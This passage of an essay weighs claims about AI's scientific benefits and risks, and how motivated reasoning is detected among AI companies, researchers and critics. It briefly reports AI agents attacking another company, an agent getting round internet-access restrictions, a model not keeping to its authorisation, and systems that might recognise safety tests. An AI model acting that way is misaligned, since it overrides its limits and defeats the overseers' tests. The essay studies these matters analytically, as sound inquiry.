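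OpenAI's results are harder to assess. In October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming them could take some time. Even when there is a Lean proof, someone must check that the formal statement means what the manuscript says it means. Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge needed it, but newer and more obscure results may not have a vetted statement. Nobody yet knows how many of the manuscripts are both correct and important.

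These achievements make Amodei's "powerful AI" much more plausible, but they are weaker evidence that it would cure diseases. Lean can reject a bad proof in hours, so a system can try thousands of ideas quickly, whereas each idea about Alzheimer's has to be tested in cells, animals and patients. "Biology is not maths," said Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, who thinks robots are nowhere near able to do the fiddly laboratory work a good student does by instinct.

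### Which results needed a general system

The table leaves out the paper that MIT disowned, because nobody can rely on its data.

| Achievement | Kind of system | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein structures | Narrow | Very well, though important details still need experiments |
| AI weather forecasts | Narrow | Very well, except for record-breaking extremes |
| GNoME's crystals | Narrow | Many predictions, but little proven use |
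| The A-Lab's materials | Several narrow systems working with robots | Critics found nothing new |
| The ART enzyme system | General | The pattern is probably real, but its function is unknown |
| The Riemann hypothesis | General, with a mathematician | Computer checks found it correct |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Apparently general | Only partly checked |

Critics can fairly say that narrow systems have done the most for people outside research. Forecasters would still have better cyclone warnings and biologists would still have AlphaFold if nobody had built a chatbot. Michael Le Page of *New Scientist* wrote that Claude's enzyme work "isn’t even close to being in the same league" as AlphaFold. In medicine, a narrow program read the Swedish mammograms well, while a general one in Nairobi did not clearly improve patients' health. These examples support Gebru and Torres's call for systems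 with defined tasks.

But the tally compares mature tools with very new ones. Researchers have had more than five years to find out how useful AlphaFold is, and about two months to do the same for the enzyme paper. In 2023 a similar table would have had almost nothing in the rows for general systems.

The successful narrow systems AlphaFold and GraphCast also had unusual advantages, since both had large datasets to learn from and people could compare each prediction with a right answer. Cancer researchers still lack such a dataset, and nobody can train a narrow system to predict something that nobody has measured, so critics can't assume that there will be an AlphaFold for every disease. Collecting the data could be a better use of public money than another chatbot, but it would take years.

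Defenders hope that general systems can do without such collections by reading scattered papers, writing their own software and following up oddities that nobody asked them to look for. The enzyme search is a small example, though it may not have needed a general system. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported using a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes.

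The Riemann hypothesis is a better example for the defenders, because no narrow system had come close to proving it. DeepMind's AlphaProof, a narrow system built to write proofs in Lean, helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A later version might eventually have proved the hypothesis, but the general system did so first, working with a mathematician who could discuss his half-formed ideas with it in ordinary language.

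This shows that general systems can bring benefits that narrow ones haven't. But the version of Claude that helped Alpöge already exists, so the proof isn't evidence that anyone needs superintelligence. If governments stopped companies from building anything much more capable, mathematicians would still have the proof, and people could keep using today's models. Defenders can reply that last year's models couldn't have found the proof, and that stopping now would give up discoveries nobody can foresee. That is true, though most of those discoveries could still come later.

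Narrow systems are not always safe either. For *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) took a program that designs medicines and normally avoids toxic molecules, and set it to seek them out instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A criminal would still have to make the poison, and a program like this could not take control of anything. Relying on narrow systems would therefore remove much of the danger of misalignment but leave some of the danger of misuse.

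The checks on Alpöge's proof suggest one way to use a general system without trusting it. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the reasoning, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them, and they should have caught any false proof Claude tried to pass off. But checking a proof doesn't protect against what a more capable system might do on its makers' computers while still working on the problem.

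## How motivated reasoning is detected

When a computer can check a mathematical proof, nobody has to ask about its author's motives. No program can check a forecast that cancer will be eliminated by 2036, so people ask whether the forecaster merely wants it to be true. They often begin by pointing out that those who stand to gain from AI tend to be hopeful about it, but the same pattern could appear if everyone were honest.

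### Honest people who disagree

Suppose a study reports that a drug designed by AI works. Ann, an engineer who joined an AI company because she expected AI to produce good drugs, had put the chance that this one works at 80%. Ben, who campaigns against the company, had put it at 20%. Both think the study is equally likely to have been careful, in which case its result is certainly right, or careless, in which case its result is no better than a coin toss.

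Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells them how far to trust the study now. Ann thinks a careful study had an 80% chance of reporting that the drug works, while Ben thinks it had a 20% chance. Both give a careless study a 50% chance of reporting it. The probability that the study was careful is therefore:

- for Ann, (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 62%
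- for Ben, (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 29%

Suppose a study finds that a drug works. By Bayes' rule, Ann's confidence that it works should rise from 80% to 92%, and Ben's from 20% to 43%. Ann then trusts the study's finding about twice as much as Ben does, and the finding happens to suit her employer. An observer might accuse them both of bias, but both took the evidence into account and followed the rule exactly.

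Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raised this kind of objection to much of the research on political bias. In one common design, everyone reads about the same study, but the researchers randomly vary whether its conclusion suits one party or the other. People usually think better of the study when the conclusion suits their own party. But members of a party also tend to believe what the party says, so a conclusion they dislike is usually one they didn't expect. The design therefore can't show whether they judged the study by party loyalty or by what they already believed.

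The objection doesn't show that anyone is unbiased. Ann's 80% may come from years of wishful reading, in which case she is applying a sound rule to a bad starting point. But nobody can tell that from her opinion of one study. To detect motivated reasoning, researchers have to separate what people want from what they already believe.

### A lawsuit with random sides

Real lawyers tend to overestimate their own side's chances, but Spamann (2024) notes that this evidence is hard to interpret because lawyers choose which side to work for. A lawyer may have taken a case because she already thought it was strong, just as Ann joined a company she already believed in.

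In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to sides at random. They used a mock lawsuit, based on a real case in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both players read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew the other had read them. They privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded after seeing the same file, and earned a reward if they came close. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without one. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 stood.

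In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate a simulated lawsuit in pairs. Among pairs who received no special instructions, plaintiffs expected an award that was on average $21,783 higher than defendants expected, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The students hadn't chosen their sides, so differences in their existing beliefs about accidents or judges should roughly have cancelled out. They also lost money if they guessed badly. The most likely explanation is that wanting to win changed how they read the case file.

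In an earlier version of the experiment, described in Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), some players learned their side before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and guessed the award. When players knew their side from the start, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it later. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so greed alone doesn't explain the difference. It seems to be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to abandon a fair estimate after making one. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019).

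The 1997 study also tested a remedy by having half of the students list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Among these students, the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell to $4,676, small enough to be due to chance, and only one pair in 23 failed to settle.

Telling people about the bias achieved nothing. Babcock and colleagues report that players who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Asking for fairness may not help much either. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but they still leaned towards the side they worked for. So someone who warns that AI companies are biased, or that their critics are, may be right about the other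 side and still be biased themselves.

The mock lawsuit involved only 49 pairs of students, playing for small sums or course grades. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side named districts that it considered comparable. Unions tended to name districts that paid teachers more. These negotiators had a lot at stake, but as Autor points out, this wasn't an experiment, and they may have named whatever districts would help them bargain. The field study therefore can't show what they believed, whereas people in the mock lawsuit gave their guesses privately and did better if the guesses were accurate.

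### A commission that arrives too late

A person who gives self-serving advice may know that it is bad, or may have talked herself into believing it. Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Bribing the Self* (2020). They asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client and offered a commission for one of them. Some advisers learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only afterwards. By the time they gave their advice, both groups had the same information and could earn the same commission.

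Advisers who knew about the commission from the start gave more biased advice than those who learned of it after judging the investments. An adviser who cared only about money would have recommended the investment that paid the commission, regardless of when she learned about it. The difference suggests that some people will give self-serving advice only if they can first persuade themselves that it is good, which is harder once they have privately decided that the other investment is better.

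Suppose 30% of advisers would recommend an investment if it paid no commission, 45% if they learned of the commission after forming an opinion, and 65% if they learned of it before. The rise from 30% to 45% would come mostly from advisers who put their own pay ahead of their opinion and would have to rationalize their advice if the client asked about it. The further rise to 65% would come from motivated reasoning, by advisers who needed a chance to convince themselves and could then defend their advice sincerely.

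Outside a laboratory, researchers can't control whether people form an opinion before or after they have something to gain from it, but they can sometimes find out what a person thought beforehand.

### News that people want to hear

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, dealt with the problem of prior beliefs more directly by giving people news they considered equally likely to be true or false. One of his questions was about the American murder rate, which was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. Participants guessed the 2016 rate, choosing a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true rate was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to say how likely each source was.

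A participant who has just said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely can learn nothing about the source from either message. The same would be true of Ann if she had put the drug's chances at 50%. After seeing the study's result, her trust in it would be (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), which is still 50%. So if Republicans trust the source more when it says that murders rose under Obama, their prior beliefs about murder can't be the reason.

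Thaler tested 987 Americans online and analysed the roughly 900 who preferred one of the two main parties. On average, they thought a message that favoured their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than one that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. People were also more inclined to trust a message saying they had outscored other participants, so the bias isn't confined to politics. A year later he preregistered his main predictions, repeated the experiment with new participants and got the same result.

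The participants probably believed the messages that favored their side, because accuracy improved their chance of a $10 bonus and many changed their own answers to match. This makes it less likely that they were just supporting their side, as people sometimes do in surveys. A more serious worry is that their first guesses were hasty, and a moment's thought brought them closer to what they had believed all along. Thaler found no sign that they spent longer thinking about news that favored their side, though this doesn't rule the explanation out.

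A nine-point gap can add up over many messages. Suppose someone is undecided on a question and hears ten uninformative messages about it. If she gives each welcome message a 54.5% chance of being true and each unwelcome one a 45.5% chance, she will end up 86% sure of the answer she prefers. This assumes she leans the same way every time, which Thaler's experiment didn't test. He lists three earlier experiments in which people learned more from good news than from bad, and five that found no clear difference.

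### Who paid for the study

Experiments can show that motives distort judgment, but not how much they distort the research that people rely on. In medicine there is good evidence of sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour their funders' interests. Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues reviewed it for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). They combined 75 papers that had compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies found that the product worked 27% more often, and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often.

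The usual quality checks didn't explain the difference. The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most checks, and better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials that compared rival drugs for psychosis. In 90% of the trials that a drug company had funded, the sponsor's own drug came out ahead. One company's trials would show that its drug beat a competitor's, and the competitor's trials would show the reverse. Companies may pay for large trials only when a drug has already done well, which would make their trials succeed more often even if everyone involved was honest. But that can't explain these contradictory results, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. A company could get such results without faking anything, for example by comparing its drug with a poor dose of the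 rival one.

Sponsors can also influence how experts interpret existing research. For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles on whether breathing other people's smoke is harmful.

| Authors of the review | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
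| No known link | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero also considered each review's quality, topic and date, and whether it was peer reviewed. Only the authors' links to the industry predicted a review's conclusion.

Tobacco companies may have persuaded these authors, or may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. The difference matters for judging the scientists' honesty, but hardly affects how far to trust their reviews. Either way, a review by an author with industry links would probably have concluded that passive smoking was harmless whether or not it was, so that conclusion was worth very little as evidence. The two such reviews that found harm deserved much more attention. Ten reviews by authors with no known link also wrongly concluded that passive smoking was harmless, which shows that people can make this mistake without being paid.

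### Why a great benefit can make a risk look small

People can misjudge a technology without having any stake in it. In the 1990s the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. There is no general reason why more beneficial technologies would be safer. If anything, among technologies in use, the riskier ones should be more beneficial, since people rarely keep something that is both dangerous and useless.

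The correlation between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk doesn't prove a mistake by itself, because a well-designed machine may be both safer and more useful than a bad one. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues therefore ran experiments, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), in which they told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that its benefits were high often judged its risks to be lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks, and those who read that its risks were high often judged its benefits to be smaller. The link was also stronger when people had to answer quickly. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that people consult a general feeling about the technology, which shapes both judgments.

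This suggests another way for a promise of utopia to encourage recklessness. People may accept a great danger because they think the reward is worth it, but a glowing description of the reward may also make the danger seem smaller, so that they accept more of it than they realise. The same mistake can happen in reverse. Reading about extinction may make someone more doubtful that AI will find new medicines, though the risk of extinction has no bearing on whether it will.

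### Doing the sum yourself

In his 1940s essay *Bulverism*, the writer C. S. Lewis mocked people who explain why their opponents are wrong without first showing that they are wrong. He named the habit after an imaginary thinker, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concluded that he would never need to refute an argument.

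Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can't settle the question by examining his psychology. She has to check the accounts herself. His wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, and then she can ask whether they caused the error. Treating his wishes as proof that the sum is wrong, without checking it, would be the genetic fallacy.

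Lewis's advice works only when the accounts are available. If he keeps them in a locked drawer and merely says that he is rich, his friend has only his word, and she has to allow for his motives as the homeowner did for the roofer's. A motive is therefore a reason to give someone's testimony less weight, but it doesn't weaken an argument that can be checked.

Checking an argument includes checking what it leaves out, and a speaker's motive is a good guide to where to look. Suppose a scientist who works for a tobacco company points out that a study of passive smoking failed to check whether some of the supposed non-smokers had once smoked. Anyone can read the study and see whether he is right, regardless of who employs him. But he probably searched for faults only in the studies that found harm. Every fault he lists may be real, and the list could still mislead a reader who doesn't know that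 the studies that found no harm have just as many.

Critics commit Bulverism if they answer a biological argument by pointing to a chief executive's shares, and so do defenders if they answer an argument about extinction by saying that the person making it enjoys feeling important or raises money by frightening people. Such accusations are tempting partly because they often contain some truth, but the two sides can trade them indefinitely without anyone learning anything about cancer or AI.

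### Tests for either side

When checking an argument can't settle it, some tests can help show how much to discount a person's judgment. A person can fail any one of them for innocent reasons, so failing several is more suspicious than failing one.

- Imagine that the evidence had come out the other way. Someone who accepts a trial with 71 patients because an AI drug did well should also accept one of the same size in which such a drug did badly. A surprising result does deserve more doubt, as Ben's sum shows, so the thing to look for is a change in standards, such as a sudden interest in sample size.
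- Find out what the person believed before she had a stake. An opinion that she formed early can't have come from money that she received later, though the money may have helped to keep it alive.
- Ask her for the weaknesses in her own case. The mock lawsuit suggests that this will make her judgment better as well as revealing how good it is. If she can name only trivial weaknesses, she probably hasn't looked for serious ones.
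- Give more weight to statements that cost the speaker something. A company that admits a failure, or a campaigner who admits that a danger has shrunk, is less likely to be saying what suits them.
- Check whether her past forecasts were wrong in one direction. If honest mistakes are equally likely to be too early or too late, the chance that ten in a row will all be too early is about 1 in 1,000. Forecasts about the same technology tend to fail together, though, so ten of them may count for only two or three.
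- Give her new information about benefits alone and see whether her estimate of the risk changes. It should stay where it was unless she can explain how the two are connected.
- Compare her with people who know as much and have less to gain. Such people can be hard to find, and even surveys of AI researchers mostly reach those who chose to work in the field, often because they already believed in it.

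## Signs of motivated reasoning in judgments about AI

If money makes people play down the dangers of AI, we would expect researchers at companies to worry less about them than researchers at universities do. So far, surveys have found little difference between the two groups.

### Researchers with and without a company salary

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The medians for industry and academia were both at least 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

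University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% named existential risk, with the same share in industry and academia. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because someone can think a catastrophe possible and still worry more about fraud or unemployment.

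Neither survey rules out motivated reasoning at the leading AI companies. "At least 5%" is consistent with a median of 5% in one group and 9% in the other. "Industry" also includes people who write software for shops and banks and own no shares in an AI company. AI Impacts thinks its latest round reached too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The comparison therefore largely leaves out the people with the most to gain.

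Researchers answered that round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The median had risen to 10%, and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. But only about a tenth of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in an earlier round and declined to answer. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from a "doomer" perspective.

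If researchers who put the chance at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%, which is still a lot of people. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought even a twofold difference unlikely, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. In 2023, respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the headline figure by themselves.

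### What people know and why they were asked

The answers vary much more between groups that came to the question in different ways. The first three rows of the table come from Grace and colleagues' summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The last comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which describes an event at Harvard.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
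|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk | The same | 4.75% |
| AI researchers in December 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, with no date | 10% |
| The Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same as the AI researchers | Between 40% and 60% |

Some of the gap arises because the questions differ, and losing power is a broader outcome than extinction. But people who spend an evening hearing about existential risk are probably more worried than most, and the Harvard study suggests self-selection as a reason for its high figures. Self-selection affects expert panels too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 specialists, 109 of them recruited through targeted outreach or a public form that let people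 nominate themselves.

Superforecasters have good forecasting records and mostly no career in AI to protect, so their low figure is some evidence that the specialists exaggerate. That evidence is weaker because the superforecasters also badly underestimated AI's chances at the mathematical olympiad. They may be calm about AI because they have less at stake, or because they underestimate what it can do.

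Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. The arguments may be good and persuade those who study them. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to study the arguments, whether or not the arguments are good. To find out which explanation is right, one would have to teach the arguments to randomly chosen experts and then ask them again how worried they are.

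Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The experts may know more about what AI can do, or they may view the field more kindly because it pays them. The leaders of the top AI companies are more optimistic still. According to Portfolio, they expect much faster progress than the typical member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Owning shares in their companies could be distorting the leaders' judgment, but they have also seen systems that the panel hasn't.

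### Forecasts that keep moving the same way

An unbiased forecaster can't predict which way she will next change her mind, because if she expected to say 2040 next year, she would say 2040 now. AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They answered 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so all three revisions moved the date earlier.

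Researchers seem to have been too cautious in their forecasts. If they had been exaggerating to attract money, we would expect them to have kept postponing the predicted date. But three revisions towards earlier dates could easily be chance, and the largest followed a single surprise, the launch of ChatGPT. The respondents also changed from round to round.

A motivated reader can find a convenient date in the survey even if the researchers are unbiased. In 2024, researchers gave 2042 as the date when machines could take over every task, and 2098 as the date when they could take over every occupation. The two events sound almost the same, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart. A company seeking investors can accurately quote 2042, and a critic of hype can just as accurately quote 2098.

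### Hope and fear in the same answers

People who look only for evidence that supports their own side should have trouble taking the other side seriously. Many AI researchers do seem to take it seriously. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if machines could do every task better than people. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. This is only a mild test, though, because respondents could easily say 5% out of politeness.

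The survey is less useful for checking whether great hopes for AI make the danger look smaller. Among optimists, 48% gave extinction-level outcomes a 5% chance, compared with 58% of researchers in general. But everyone had to divide 100 percentage points among five outcomes, so giving more to the good ones left less for the bad.

A better survey would ask separately how likely AI is to cure most cancers if people keep control of it, and how likely they are to lose control. More capable AI would probably be both better at finding drugs and harder to control, so people who judged each question on its merits might rate both outcomes likely or both unlikely. If people who rated cures likely tended to rate loss of control unlikely, that would be a reason to suspect motivated reasoning, but not proof of it, because a more reliable system may be both more useful and safer.

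Researchers also tend to discount other people's fears. Grace and colleagues found that 55% of researchers blamed public concern about AI's future risks largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research, although most researchers gave some form of catastrophe at least a 5% chance. The 55% may have been thinking of people who fear the kind of robots shown in films, or they may resemble the students in the mock lawsuit, who expected bias only in their opponents.

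### When the evidence comes out the other way

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's bad behaviour as a warning but take little comfort from good behaviour. Part of this apparent double standard is justified. Suppose a dangerous system would misbehave in 20% of safety tests and a safe one in 5%. By Bayes' rule, one bad result multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 20/5, or 4. One clean result multiplies them by 80/95, or about 0.84, so the bad result should change people's minds much more.

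But ten clean tests in a row, if they are independent, would cut the odds that the system is dangerous by about 82%. A critic who is just as afraid after a hundred clean tests must think that a dangerous system would pass them as easily as a safe one. That may be true of a system clever enough to recognise a test, but the critic should then say what other evidence would be reassuring. Otherwise, the belief cannot be refuted.

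Amodei can use the same arithmetic. He treated Claude's enzyme find as a possible step towards his promised cures, and he probably wouldn't have moved his deadline back if the search had found nothing. This too is defensible up to a point, because one success can show that a method works, while one failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. But if several years of such searches led to no treatments, he ought to move the deadline, and refusing would be a sign of motivated reasoning.

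### Giving something up

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested (became his to keep). Anthropic went public two months later. In posts quoted by International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives "express fear privately" but choose milder words for the press.

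The shares he lost by resigning are good evidence that he meant his warning, because someone who wanted to advertise Anthropic's power to investors would have kept his stake. They are weaker evidence that he is right. He may have had other reasons to leave, and the warning made him famous. A company with thousands of employees will also have a few who are much more frightened than the rest, and newspapers write about the one who resigns.

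Hubinger's support therefore matters more in one way, because he stayed. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that he made his estimate of more than 10% public while working for a company that was about to sell shares. That counts against the idea that a salary keeps people quiet. But his job is to make AI safe, and that job is more important if the danger is great. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, also backed the warning. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He doesn't need Anthropic's approval, but he has warned about AI for years, so his reputation gives him a reason not to change his mind.

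Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar financial risk in 2024. He left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep such shares, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused, so his refusal is just as strong evidence of his sincerity.

Signing a letter takes less sacrifice than resigning, particularly when many colleagues sign it too, so the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation. It can be better evidence of how widely people inside the companies share a view, if readers know how many were asked and refused.

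In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. It appeared two months before the share sale, when a promise of slower growth might have put investors off. But the outside evaluators were the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone. A slowdown that binds every company does the leaders little harm and may protect their lead. Holding back a profitable model while rivals carried on would have been much stronger evidence against bias.

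OpenAI came closer to doing that. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused more work after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

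These decisions delayed products that could have earned a lot of money, so short-term sales evidently aren't the only influence on OpenAI's judgment. But a company that cared only about profit might also withhold a model that breaks into other companies, to avoid lawsuits and angry politicians. The pauses also followed accidents, so they are little help in judging whether OpenAI underestimates dangers that haven't yet caused any trouble.

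All these actions test whether people believe their warnings. The promises have no equally expensive test, though one would be easy to design. A chief executive could accept shares that he would forfeit to charity unless cancer deaths fell by a stated amount by 2036. If he refused, he might only be showing ordinary caution about his savings, but investors could reasonably be just as cautious with theirs.

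### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics together with experts who were worried about AI, and had them examine their disagreement for months. Neither group changed its views much, which could suggest that both were defending a side but doesn't prove it.

Honest people could have behaved the same way. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%. Bringing the sceptic up to 25% would take evidence about 330 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Arguments the sceptic has mostly heard before can't do that. If they disagree about what AI will do in 2035, the evidence that would settle the matter doesn't exist yet, so neither should move far in 2023 or 2026.

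In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. For each conflicting pair, they looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

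| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

One of their examples is the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the danger is manageable. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had just published a book on why AI can't be controlled, thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones.

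The two sides mostly share the same values and disagree about mechanisms and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues note that the months-long debates led to the same conclusion. Wishful thinking can distort forecasts the most, because nobody can check them for years. But honest people will also disagree most about what they can't check, so we can't tell from this pattern who is biased. The podcast study covers only what guests said in public. It also used language models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all have a stake in the debate, to extract the arguments, though human reviewers checked the extraction.

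A more telling sign would be that someone's answers to separate questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could repair its mistakes, all fall on the same side. If honest answers to five such questions were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, only about one person in 16 would have all five on the same side. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes in discussing Field's survey that AI experts tend to fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool that people can control and another that sees it as an agent that they can't. Loyalty to a camp could make someone's answers line up, but so could a single honest belief. For example, someone convinced that AI will never be more than a tool could consistently come down on the same side of all five questions.

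### What the critics stand to gain

Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book about extinction, and their institute depends on donors who fear it. Becker sells a book about why technological utopias are foolish. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the AI industry, and that reputation would suffer if language models cured cancer. These stakes are tiny compared with a founder's $21 billion. But small stakes were enough to bias the students in the mock lawsuit, so critics can't assume that having smaller stakes protects them from bias.

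The critics' interests also differ. People who warn of extinction gain attention if AI looks powerful, while people who call the promises hype gain attention if it looks weak. Self-interest might explain why each group exaggerates, but it isn't evidence that the critics as a whole are biased in one direction.

Grants may be a stronger source of bias than royalties. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the dangers of AI, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts replies that such funding is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. The first point is weak, because if all the easy funding comes from people worried about AI, an organisation that kept finding no danger might find it harder to get. A better defence is that the researchers registered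 their analysis in advance and published the anonymised data, so sceptics can check the work.

*Existential risk from ai survey results* was more open about the problem. Its writer, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, said that his employer and his well-known fears might have swayed respondents' answers, though he hadn't expected the effect to be large. He deserves some credit for the admission, because it made his results less impressive.

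Some funders of work on AI's dangers have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested in Anthropic. A ban on advanced AI would have hurt those investments, so greed does not explain their spending on its dangers well. But greed could explain a preference for safety research that lets the companies carry on over campaigns to stop them. One could look for that preference by comparing how much money each kind of work receives, though a funder might honestly think that research achieves more.

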